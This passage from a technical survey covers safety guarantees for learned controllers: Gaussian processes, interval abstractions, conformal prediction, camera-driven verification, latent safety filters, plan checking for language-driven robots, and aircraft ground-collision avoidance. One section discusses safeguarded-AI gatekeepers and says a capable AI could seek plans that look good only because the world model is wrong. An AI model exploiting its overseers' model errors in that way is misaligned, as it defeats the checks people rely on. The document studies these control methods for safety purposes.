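Engineers who fit a model first often use a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an error bar for every input. They begin with a guess, a scale for how far the true values may lie from it, and a rule for how strongly the values at neighbouring inputs are correlated. Each measurement then moves nearby predictions towards the measured value and shrinks their error bars.

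For example, suppose the guess is that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² at every speed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the correlation between two speeds that differ by s is ρ = exp(−s²/50), which fades over 5 to 10 m/s. The engineers make one exact measurement, 5.4 m/s² at 20 m/s, which is 0.6 below the guess. At a speed that differs from 20 m/s by s, the prediction becomes 6 − 0.6ρ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − ρ²).

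| Speed | ρ | Predicted braking | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 1 | 5.40 | 0 | 5.40 |
| 22.5 m/s | 0.88 | 5.47 | 0.24 | 5.00 |
| 30 m/s | 0.14 | 5.92 | 0.50 | 4.93 |

At 30 m/s, where nobody has tested the brakes, a controller that used only the predictions would brake latest relative to its speed, while one that used the last column would be most careful. Schoellig and colleagues list two kinds of guarantee that engineers build on this approach. The system stays within its limits with a chosen probability or, if engineers treat the error bars as hard bounds on the error, in the worst case.

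Both depend on the starting guess and scale that the engineer chooses. Braking of 1 m/s² on ice lies ten standard deviations below the guess of 6 m/s², so this model gives such weak braking almost no probability until someone measures it. The error bars also apply to one speed at a time. A controller that relies on them at hundreds of states needs wider error bars for all of them to hold at once.

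### Ranges of probabilities

The synthesis methods described earlier can use a learned Gaussian process. Lahijanian's group, for instance, divides the state space into cells and uses the model's error bars to compute a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another. This gives an interval Markov decision process, a finite abstraction in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

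Engineers can also get these ranges by counting outcomes. Suppose they try the same command 1,000 times from one cell. The robot reaches the goal cell 950 times, stops one cell short 40 times and hits a wall 10 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n trials the true probability of an outcome lies within √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) of the measured share, with confidence 1 − β. For n = 1,000 and β = 5%, the margin is 0.043, so the probability of reaching the goal cell lies between 0.907 and 0.993 with 95% confidence.

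Synthesis is again a game, in which the controller picks a command and an opponent picks the probabilities within their ranges that are worst for the controller. Suppose the robot completes its task with certainty from the goal cell, with probability 0.8 from the cell before it, and never after hitting the wall. The opponent sets the goal cell to its lowest value, 0.907, and the wall to its highest, 0.053, which leaves 0.040 for the cell in between. The command's worst-case probability of success is 0.907 + 0.8 × 0.040 = 0.939, compared with 0.982 if the program had used the measured shares. The program repeats this calculation backwards through all the cells and picks the command with the highest worst-case probability in each. The real robot's probability of success is at least the final figure, provided that every range contains the true probability.

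The ranges matter most when engineers have tested some commands less than others. Suppose the robot tried a second command only 50 times and reached the goal cell 48 times. Its success rate of 0.96 looks better than the first command's, but its range starts at 0.77, so the program chooses the first. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) reports that controllers computed from ranges are significantly more robust than those computed from single estimates. It also notes that the error grows with the length of the task in most other abstraction methods, but not in its own.

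If an abstraction has 10,000 arrows and each range is right with 95% confidence, about 500 of the ranges may be wrong. To keep the chance that any range is wrong to at most 5%, engineers allow each one a failure chance of 0.05/10,000. With 1,000 samples, making the requirement 10,000 times as strict widens each range only from ±0.043 to ±0.080.

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car that must park in a maze. The method uses recordings of where the car was, what it was told to do and where it ended up. It also needs a Lipschitz constant, because each recording starts at one point of a cell but the guarantee has to cover the whole cell. Around each recorded end point, the program computes the region where the car could have ended up if it had started elsewhere in the same cell.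 If the whole region lies inside a target cell, the recording counts towards the lower bound on the probability of reaching that cell. If the region only partly overlaps the cell, the recording counts only towards the upper bound.

Smaller starting cells make these regions smaller. The method could guarantee nothing useful with the 144 cells undivided. It succeeded once the program split each cell into four or nine parts, and the car parked safely in 100 simulated runs. But the abstraction took 72 minutes to build and used 200 million recorded steps, for a model with only two state variables. A real car recording one step per second would need more than six years to collect them.

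Knowing part of the dynamics reduces what must be learned from data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a method for systems whose equations are linear apart from an unknown disturbance. The known equations determine which transitions are possible, so data are needed only to estimate how often the disturbance causes each one.

### Conformal prediction

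Another method gives a guarantee for a learned component without any model of it. Suppose a car uses a neural network to predict where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers run the network on recordings of 99 pedestrians not used in training and measure the error of each prediction. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the next pedestrian will be within 0.8 m of the predicted position with a probability of at least 95%, so the car keeps that much extra clearance.

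If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 95 is 95%. The argument requires no other assumption about the network, the pedestrians or the distribution of the errors. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. For K runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is the error in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With δ = 5% and fewer than 19 runs, that place is past the end of the list and the margin is infinite.

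Suppose a car plans over 20 time steps and all 20 predictions must be within their margins. One way to guarantee this is to split the 5% risk into 20 parts of 0.25%, calibrate each step separately and add up the risks, a method called a union bound. Each step then needs at least 399 runs. The margins also come out too wide, because a large error in predicting a pedestrian at one step is usually followed by another at the next, and the union bound counts those failures separately.

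It is better to calibrate a single score for each run, the largest of its 20 errors. Errors late in the plan are much bigger than early ones and would otherwise determine every score, so engineers first divide each error by a typical size for its step. Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on simulated pedestrians, with 596 calibration runs and a plan of 2.5 seconds. The union bound covered 99.4% of new runs on average, and the single score covered 94.6%, just under the target of 95%, with smaller margins.

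### What the 95% means

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 pedestrians that the engineers might have recorded, so the margin from the set they did record may cover more or less than 95% of future pedestrians. If the errors vary continuously, the share covered follows a beta distribution with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2 points. About one set in 40 gives a margin that covers fewer than 90%.

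Engineers can get a guarantee about the specific margin they computed by choosing a higher-ranked error as the margin. One formula in Lindemann and colleagues' survey raises the 95% by √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), where K is the number of runs and β is the accepted chance of an unlucky set of runs. For β = 5%, this takes about 640 runs. The scenario approach gives the same guarantee with 59 runs if engineers use the largest of the 59 errors as the margin, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%.

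The 95% is also an average over situations. If one pedestrian in ten appears at night, the margin could cover 99% of pedestrians by day and only 59% at night and still reach 95% overall. Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee 95% in every situation without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, which needs enough runs for each, or scale the margin by a second network's estimate of how hard the case is. Scaling usually spreads the failures more evenly, but its guarantee is still an average.

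### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if the new pedestrian does not come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution and rain makes them 1.5 times as large, a margin that covered 95% of them in dry weather covers about 81%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as causes of such a mismatch, and Lindemann and colleagues add the difference between a simulator and the road.

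If engineers can bound the size of the shift, they can account for it in the margin, a method called robust conformal prediction. One simple measure of size is the largest change in the probability of any event. If that is 3 percentage points, a margin calibrated for 98% still covers at least 95% after the shift, but the engineers need 49 runs instead of 19. If it is 5 points, they would have to calibrate for 100%, which makes the margin infinite. The method therefore works only for shifts known in advance to be small.

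Weighting is more precise when engineers know what has changed. If 10% of the calibration runs were in rain but the car will drive in rain half the time, each rainy run counts five times and each dry run a little over half. This works only if the amount of rain is the only change, so pedestrians in the rain must be as predictable as they were in the recordings. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the weights are very hard to calculate for cameras and long trajectories, which has held back practical use. Its method starts from a policy that engineers already consider safe and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. The engineers then choose the ratio between the two policies instead of having to estimate it.

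A third repair adjusts the margin while the car drives. The program widens the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each error that does not. At a 5% target, 19 successes undo the widening from one failure. This needs no assumption about the shift, but it only guarantees the share of failures in the long run, so many failures can occur within an hour if enough successes follow.

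The distribution shift that is hardest to remove comes from the controller itself. Engineers record pedestrians while the car drives without an extra margin, then use the recordings to calculate one. Once the car keeps that margin, pedestrians react to it and the recordings no longer describe their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution* (2025) calls this an endogenous shift and looks for a margin that is still correct after pedestrians have reacted to it. Suppose that when the car keeps a margin of q metres, the margin it needs is 0.8 + 0.3q metres. The engineers calculate 0.8 m, then 1.04 m, then 1.11 m, and the values settle at 1.14 m. If pedestrians reacted so strongly that each extra metre of margin increased the margin needed by more than a metre, the values would never settle.

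Other methods limit how much each update can change the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines these gradual changes with robust conformal prediction. It criticizes earlier repairs for needing constant recalibration, giving guarantees that hold only as long-run averages, or ignoring how the planner affects the people around it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar idea to barrier and Lyapunov controllers. A threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data, so the method adds an offset to the threshold for each new policy to account for the change in behaviour. These methods need a bound on how strongly the surroundings react to a change in policy, and nobody has a reliable one for human drivers and pedestrians.

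The simplest way to handle distribution shift is to freeze the finished controller and test it again under the conditions in which it will run. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for controllers that switch to a learned safety filter. If 300 new runs produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the system is safe from at least 99% of starting states. This agrees with the 3/n rule for road tests. The guarantee does not require a theory of the shift, but it no longer applies once the software is updated.

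### The dispute over general AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from vehicles to general-purpose AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world), a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. The group includes Sanjit Seshia, who helped to define Verified AI; Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex; and Alessandro Abate, who worked on both the parking study and Samari and colleagues' survey.

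The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. In the original plan, AI systems help people write the models and proofs. The result serves as a gatekeeper, a safety filter on a much larger scale, that lets a powerful but untrusted AI act only within proven limits. The intended uses were bounded tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

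Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for a proof to give strong guarantees about it. Engineers can measure a car's brakes, but to prove that a new molecule will harm nobody, they would need a far more complete model of the human body than any that exists, along with data on the people who might come into contact with the molecule. Better theorem provers would not supply that model.

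Supporters of the plan reply that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is conservative. It can give ranges instead of exact values, as an interval Markov decision process does, and the proof then covers every set of values within those ranges. The system can also check the model at runtime, as the monitors in the previous section do. And developers can start with tasks that people already model well.

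The replies work for some tasks and not for others. Even a car becomes impractical if its model allows for ice everywhere, and a model that covered everything an AI with open internet access might cause would rule out nearly every action. A monitor may detect the mismatch too late, as on the wet road. A capable AI also makes the endogenous shift extreme, because it would search for plans that look good in the model, including plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Dickson's objection therefore stands for an assistant that talks to millions of people. It is much weaker for a grid controller, because the controller outputs only a short list of power settings and engineers have measured the physics of the grid for a century.

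## Do the methods work for controllers driven by cameras or by language?

Most controllers proved safe so far receive a short list of numbers, such as a distance and a speed. A camera image is a list of thousands of numbers, and none of them is the distance to a pedestrian. Researchers have complete safety proofs for camera-driven controllers only in small simulated examples. On real robots, they use filters that prevent many accidents but don't guarantee safety. The guarantees are narrower still for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

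### Why nobody can write the requirement over pixels

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) points out that proofs about vehicles assume the system is given the position of every relevant obstacle, at least within some error. The rule "always d > 0" is usable only because the car receives d, the distance to the obstacle, as an input. If a camera is the only sensor, an engineer would have to state which combinations of pixel values show an obstacle 36 m ahead, for any shape, colour and lighting.

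The seminar report by Jansen and colleagues includes an open problem from Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex) and three co-authors, who consider being able to state properties for networks that take images or natural language as important as verifying larger networks. Even a faster verifier needs a stated property to check.

Scale is also a serious problem. A colour image of 200 × 360 pixels contains 216,000 numbers. Shrinking it to 8 × 16 grey pixels leaves 128, which is still far too many to divide into cells.

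Network verifiers usually check small changes to each pixel of one recorded image, as in the image benchmarks of Ladner and colleagues' competition. These checks don't cover changes like rain and shadows.

Fulton and colleagues suggest requirements about time instead. One is object permanence, which requires that a pedestrian detected in one frame is still detected in the next. Engineers can write this without defining a pedestrian, because it compares the detector's output only with its own earlier output. But a detector that never reports anybody satisfies it. Verifying it would also take new tools, because the tools that verify motion over time can handle only a few variables, while those that can handle the many inputs of an image network check only a single moment.

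### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) states the requirement in terms of the aircraft's state instead of pixels. The aircraft is small, taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A simple formula then turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

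The researchers replaced the camera with a generator, a network trained to draw the image that the camera would take. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers, which stand for everything else that varies, such as how much of a dash in the centre line is in view. The generator's output feeds directly into the controller, so the two together form one network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then goes like this:

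1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the two extra numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Work backwards from the cells off the runway to find the starting cells from which the aircraft might leave it, and forwards from the starting cells to see where it can end up.

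The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a narrow region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The cells without a proof are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. This is expected because an aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 10 degrees outwards drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s and has about 0.6 seconds to turn.

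The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This is a good test for gross failures, and it showed that a second generator could not produce the dashes properly. But a small distance does not mean the controller steers the same way for both images. The researchers also cut the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced strange images near the ends, which made the proof easier but narrowed what it covers.

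The images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200 m stretch of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), the earlier team shrank them from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones and replaced its first generator with a smaller network that imitates it, to make verification feasible.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) observes that the camera affects the control loop only through the controller, so a generator that replaces the camera has to match it only in what the controller responds to. If the controller ignores the sky, for example, generating a sky of the wrong colour does not weaken the proof. Someone still has to measure the match on real images, and the measurement covers only a sample of them.

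### From a runway to a braking car

Cai and colleagues also built a harder test, similar to this report's running example. A car starts up to 60 m from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 m/s, and must stop before reaching it. A network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 × 32 pixels. The car slows at 2.5 m/s² without braking and at 7.9 m/s² with full braking. Of the grid's 100 × 100 cells, their method proved 2,669 safe, found failures in 3,463 and could not decide the other 3,868.

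Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all of them. For 2,208 of the newly proved cells, a forward calculation of the states the car can reach was enough. Another 1,105 needed calculations in both directions. For these, the program computes the states the car can reach after some steps, works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it in the remaining time, and checks that the two sets do not overlap. Each calculation covers only part of the run, so less overestimation accumulates.

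| Stand-in for the camera | Verified by | GPU-hours | Safe | Failing | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, original generator | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, original generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

According to the stopping formula, nearly a third of the grid is too close to the obstacle for any controller to stop in time, which accounts for most of the 3,464 failing cells. In the colour version, the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

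The complete result relies on the less accurate stand-in for the camera. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the original grey generator scores 0.45 against simulated camera frames not used in its training. It reproduces the average brightness but not the shapes. Akinwande and colleagues trained a replacement that scores 0.71 for grey images and 0.82 for colour, with fewer than a tenth as many weights. Unlike the original's, its extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting, each with a range, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers.

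The computation needed for verification also depends on the network that reads the distance. With ten GPU-hours for each design, the program verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network with an average error of 0.38 m, but only 10 cells for the larger attention-based network in the original benchmark, which has an average error of 0.17 m. The more accurate network is therefore much harder to verify, and the colour results in the table use the less accurate one. Akinwande and colleagues also state that they have no formal guarantee relating their generator to the camera it replaces.

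### Passing the error on to the controller

A simpler approach leaves the images out of the proof. The engineer bounds the error of the network's estimate and designs the controller for the worst case within that bound. If the network never overestimates a distance by more than 10%, the car at 20 m/s can treat every estimate as 10% too high and start to brake at an estimated 38.9 m instead of 35.3 m, and the rest of the proof doesn't change.

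The bound is hard to justify, because an average error of 0.38 m does not limit the error in any single frame. If the errors were normally distributed with that average size, the network would overestimate by more than 1.4 m in about one frame in 740, or about 100 frames an hour at 20 frames a second. A single bad frame does little harm because the next arrives a twentieth of a second later, but low sun can spoil every frame for several seconds. Conformal prediction gives a margin that holds with a stated probability, subject to the limits described in the previous section. The most important is that the calibration images must resemble those the car will meet.

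No margin helps if the network misses an object altogether, because then there is no estimate to correct. An early system by Fulton and colleagues learned to play a video game from the screen while a formally derived monitor blocked unsafe moves. Learning from the screen let it pursue goals that the safety model left out, such as collecting bird seed. To find the objects to avoid, it compared the screen with stored pictures of them. But nobody had verified this matching, and the monitor could not protect the player from an object that the matching overlooked. Such matching is harder in traffic, where an object's appearance varies much more than in a video game.

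### Filters that work on a learned summary of the scene

Some failures are hard to describe in terms of a physical state. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but nobody can write down the positions of all the sweets or the physics of the bag. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed using a neural network to extract a state from camera images. An encoder would compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, that keeps what matters for control and drops the lighting and texture. Engineers would then learn how the latent state changes over time and verify the system on latent states, which formal tools can handle.

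What researchers have built so far is a filter rather than a proof. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, recorded 1,300 attempts to handle a bag of Skittles, most of them random movements and 150 of them deliberate spills. From these they trained a world model, a network that predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action. They also trained a classifier ℓ that is negative when sweets have spilled. The filter uses a value V, defined by

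V(state) = the smaller of ℓ(state) and the best V that any action can reach next

V is negative if a spill has happened or, more importantly, if no action can now prevent one. In a simulated test, a robot nudged two blocks so hard that they fell over. V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, once they were down. The filter predicts V after each proposed action and takes over when the predicted value is close to zero.

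On the real arm, a badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in 4, losing only one sweet in three of those. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about 3% of such experiments, so the benefit is probably real. Its size is uncertain, since 4 spills in 15 lifts are compatible with a true rate from 8% to 55%. The filter did not interfere with a good policy. It also worked with bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer.

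There is no proof because the latent state is too large to cover with a grid. On the real robot it has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues trained another network to approximate V. They say that errors in the world model, the classifier and this approximation leave the method without formal assurance. At best, the robot avoids what its world model predicts to be a failure.

#### When the world model is wrong

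In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) make the filter check its predictions at each step by comparing the model's predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. The filter uses the lowest V within a certain distance of the next prediction, and it increases that distance when recent predictions have been poor. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Several other filters did not detect the change, and the car crashed. With this filter, the prediction error rose immediately and the car steered away.

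Four filters ran on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded movements. Under ordinary conditions, all four prevented many failures. When the movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, Nakamura's filter prevented few. When the images arrived late, the new filter prevented failure in twice as many throws as the best of the other three. It takes 40 ms per step, more than twice as long as the others, but that is fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

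Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the distance that the filter allows for. With the settings they used on the real arm, the bound is weak: for a ten-second run, with a probability of at least 75%, the error is too large in at most 56% of the steps. The theorem doesn't bound how often the arm drops tomatoes, and they claim no formal safety guarantee.

#### What the summary leaves out

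A deeper problem is that an encoder may discard information needed for safety. Researchers usually train it to make the next latent state easy to predict, and a latent state that omits an obstacle can be very easy to predict. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, every filter that receives only that state must treat them alike.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested latent safety filters in a simulated maze where a ball has to roll past a block to reach a goal. Only the camera images show the block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model's training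 raised this to 10%. A separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, reached 86%.

They then set every filter to accept about 2% of dangerous pushes and let the planner run.

| Filter works on | Safe pushes refused | Dangerous pushes accepted, block only | Goals reached | Runs ending against a wall | Runs ending against the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
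| Planner's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The third column shows that an average guarantee can be misleading. All the filters accept only about 2% of dangerous pushes overall, but most of the dangers are walls, which the ball's position and speed reveal without a camera. The first filter accepts 15% of the pushes that are dangerous because of the block. It also stops the ball so often that the ball reaches only about half as many goals. The separate encoder removes most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, although its runs end against a wall more often than those of the other two filters. The 2% holds for random pushes like those in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the pushes that a planner chooses.

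Cao and Bansal's correction compares a predicted latent state with an observed one, so it would not help if the encoder misses the block and neither state represents it. The two states can then agree perfectly until the ball hits the block.

### Searching a simulator for failures

When engineers cannot prove that a system meets its specification, they use falsification instead. They put the camera, the network and the vehicle into a simulator, and a program searches for a scene in which the vehicle breaks its specification. The program uses the robustness value to judge whether it is getting closer to such a scene.

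Suppose the braking car's network overestimates distances more as the sun gets lower: by 1% when the sun is 50 degrees above the horizon, 4% at 30 degrees and 7% at 10 degrees. If the car starts to brake from 20 m/s when its estimate reaches 36 m, it stops 2.3 m, 1.3 m and 0.3 m before the obstacle. A test that reports only whether the car collides has the same result in all three cases. The robustness value of "always d > 0" falls from 2.3 to 0.3, so the program tests a lower sun angle. At 5 degrees the error is 9%, and the car hits the obstacle.

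VerifAI, a toolkit from Seshia's group at Berkeley, automates this kind of search. It works with Scenic, a language for describing a family of scenes in a short program, for instance scenes with a pedestrian 10 to 40 m ahead who is partly behind a parked van. Each run samples one scene from the description, and VerifAI can use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next.

Random search is often enough to find failures. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, sampling starting states and lighting conditions at random found most of the failing runs, and the program rechecked each one in more precise arithmetic. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went on cells that the older method had left undecided, nearly all of it to prove them safe, and only one of these cells turned out to contain a failure. Finding the other 3,463 failing cells therefore took very little computing. This test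 favours random search, though, because a third of the cells fail. It would miss a fault that appears in one scene in a million.

The search varies only what somebody listed as a variable, such as the sun, and it will never try a wet lens if the simulator can't model one. Simulated physics can also be wrong. *VLPSA* (2026), a study of robot arms, describes a widely used simulator that computes contact with simplified shapes, which can extend beyond the objects' visible outlines. The arm can then collide with an invisible part of a shape, and this can push it into the visible outline of an object.

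For these reasons, a failure in simulation is more useful than a success. Engineers can try to reproduce a failure on a test track, and Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred on real machines.

### Robots that follow language

A vision-language-action model is a single large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs robot arm movements. These models are far too large for the verifiers described earlier, and the instruction is not a formula, so researchers have mostly added filters.

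*VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. In a simulated benchmark with obstacles around the objects to be handled, the share of runs without a collision rose from 19% to 78% when the arm could only shift its hand, and from 17% to 69% when it could also turn the hand. The barrier condition held at every step in the runs that the paper plots, but almost a third of the runs with full movement contained a collision. The likely causes are things the condition does not cover, such as a wrong estimate of an obstacle's shape or a part of the arm that the filter does not model.

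Later filters protect the whole arm. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, the filter raised the share of runs that finished the task without any collision from 29% to 50%. AEGIS reached 45% in the same test and collided in 36% of runs, compared with 27% for the newer filter. The choice of benchmark makes all such results look better. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the obstacles move for 1.5 seconds and then stop, at a speed the designers chose so that a competent filter should succeed.

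A filter can also take its rule in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters trained for one rule each with a single filter that takes the rule as a sentence. Both kinds reduced collisions, but perception again limited them. When they had to find the obstacles in camera images instead of receiving their positions, collision rates in the two collision-avoidance tasks were still between 46% and 72%.

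#### Testing success rates

A statistical test needs only a fair sample of tasks and somebody to judge the results, so it works without access to the model or a formula for the instruction. But it can take many runs. An engineer needs about 900 runs of each robot to distinguish an 80% success rate from an 85% one, with the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes a run, those 1,800 runs take 60 hours on a real arm.

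In the multi-link study, the model completed 62.9% of its tasks without the filter and 61.4% with it. The difference is not significant, but in a small sample this does not show that the filter has no effect on task completion. A further test could not establish that the two rates lie within three percentage points of each other. The size of any reduction in task completion is therefore unknown, but probably small.

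#### Checking a plan before the robot acts

Other robots use a general language model to plan. The model turns an instruction into a list of steps, such as "open the microwave" and "put the cup inside", and separate skills carry them out. Such a list is much easier to check than a stream of arm movements. Before the robot moves, a program can run the steps through the automaton of a temporal logic formula and reject the plan if it violates the formula. The language model can then try again.

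The rule "never put metal in the microwave" can be written as G(in microwave → not metal). The checker goes through the plan and determines which propositions are true at each step. It can work out from the plan that the cup is in the microwave, but not whether the cup is metal. In many designs, the same model that wrote the plan also supplies this label from a camera image. If the model mistakes an enamelled steel cup for a ceramic one, it plans to heat the cup and labels it "not metal", and the plan passes. The check is sound, but it shows only that the plan obeys the rule if the labels are right.

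### When the model supplies both the plan and the labels

Suppose the model mislabels the cup in 2% of scenes. If the checker uses the model's label, it catches none of these errors, and the robot heats metal in 2% of the scenes where it is told to heat the cup. If the checker instead uses a separate sensor that misses 5% of metal cups independently of the model, both fail in only 0.1% of scenes. This is why the backup in the Simplex design has to work differently from the main controller.

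A motion filter can have the same dependence. A robot has to touch the object it is picking up and avoid the rest, so its filter must distinguish the target from other objects. *Your Model Already Knows* identifies the target from the policy's own attention, the part of the image that the network weights most heavily when it chooses a movement. This needs no extra model and works with different policies. But if the policy misinterprets the instruction and reaches for the wrong object, the filter is likely to treat that object as the target and let the arm touch it.

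Guarantees that do not depend on the model's labels still hold. If a depth sensor measures where the obstacles are, a barrier filter keeps the arm away from them whatever the model plans, within the limits of the sensor and the arm's dynamics. In the *VLPSA* simulations, the model sometimes directed the arm to pick up an object that the filter barred it from touching. The arm failed at the task but stayed outside the barred region.

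A plan check can also enforce rules about the robot's own actions, such as "never open the oven while holding a pan" and "close the drawer before driving away", even if the language model is wrong about everything else. These rules depend on the gripper, the joints and the order of the steps, which the robot measures directly. Someone must still confirm the formula, since translation from English can go wrong as described earlier. A statistical test also remains valid if people or instruments judge the runs, but not if the model grades its own work.

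The hard cases are rules that depend on properties no instrument can measure. A thermometer can measure whether the stove is hot and a metal detector can detect whether the cup is metal, but no sensor can detect that a vase is fragile or that a parcel belongs to somebody else. Only a person or a second model can provide an independent label for these properties, and a second model trained on similar pictures will often make the same mistakes.

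## What has been used on real vehicles, and what do regulators accept?

Most methods used on real vehicles guard against dangers that sensors can measure, such as the ground below an aircraft or the car ahead. Engineers have rarely proved a whole vehicle safe. They have usually proved properties of a simplified model, used software to monitor the real vehicle, and relied on tests for the rest.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

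The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. It resembles the Simplex design, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times normal gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, including a student who had passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, though the laboratory helped to develop it.

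The system waits until the last moment so that it doesn't disturb a pilot who is flying low on purpose. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s sinks 100 m every second. It loses about 140 m while pulling up at 5 g, and another 100 m for each second it takes to roll upright. If the terrain map puts a hill 50 m too low, the system acts half a second late.

The developers' requirements, listed in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore cover the map's accuracy as well as the manoeuvre. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The system must also stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it needs has failed. These exceptions limit any guarantee, since the system provides no protection while inactive.

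*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The case for the system rests mainly on flight tests, which began in 2009, and its service record. Its use shows that pilots and an air force will accept a program that overrides a human, but it provides little evidence about learned controllers.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

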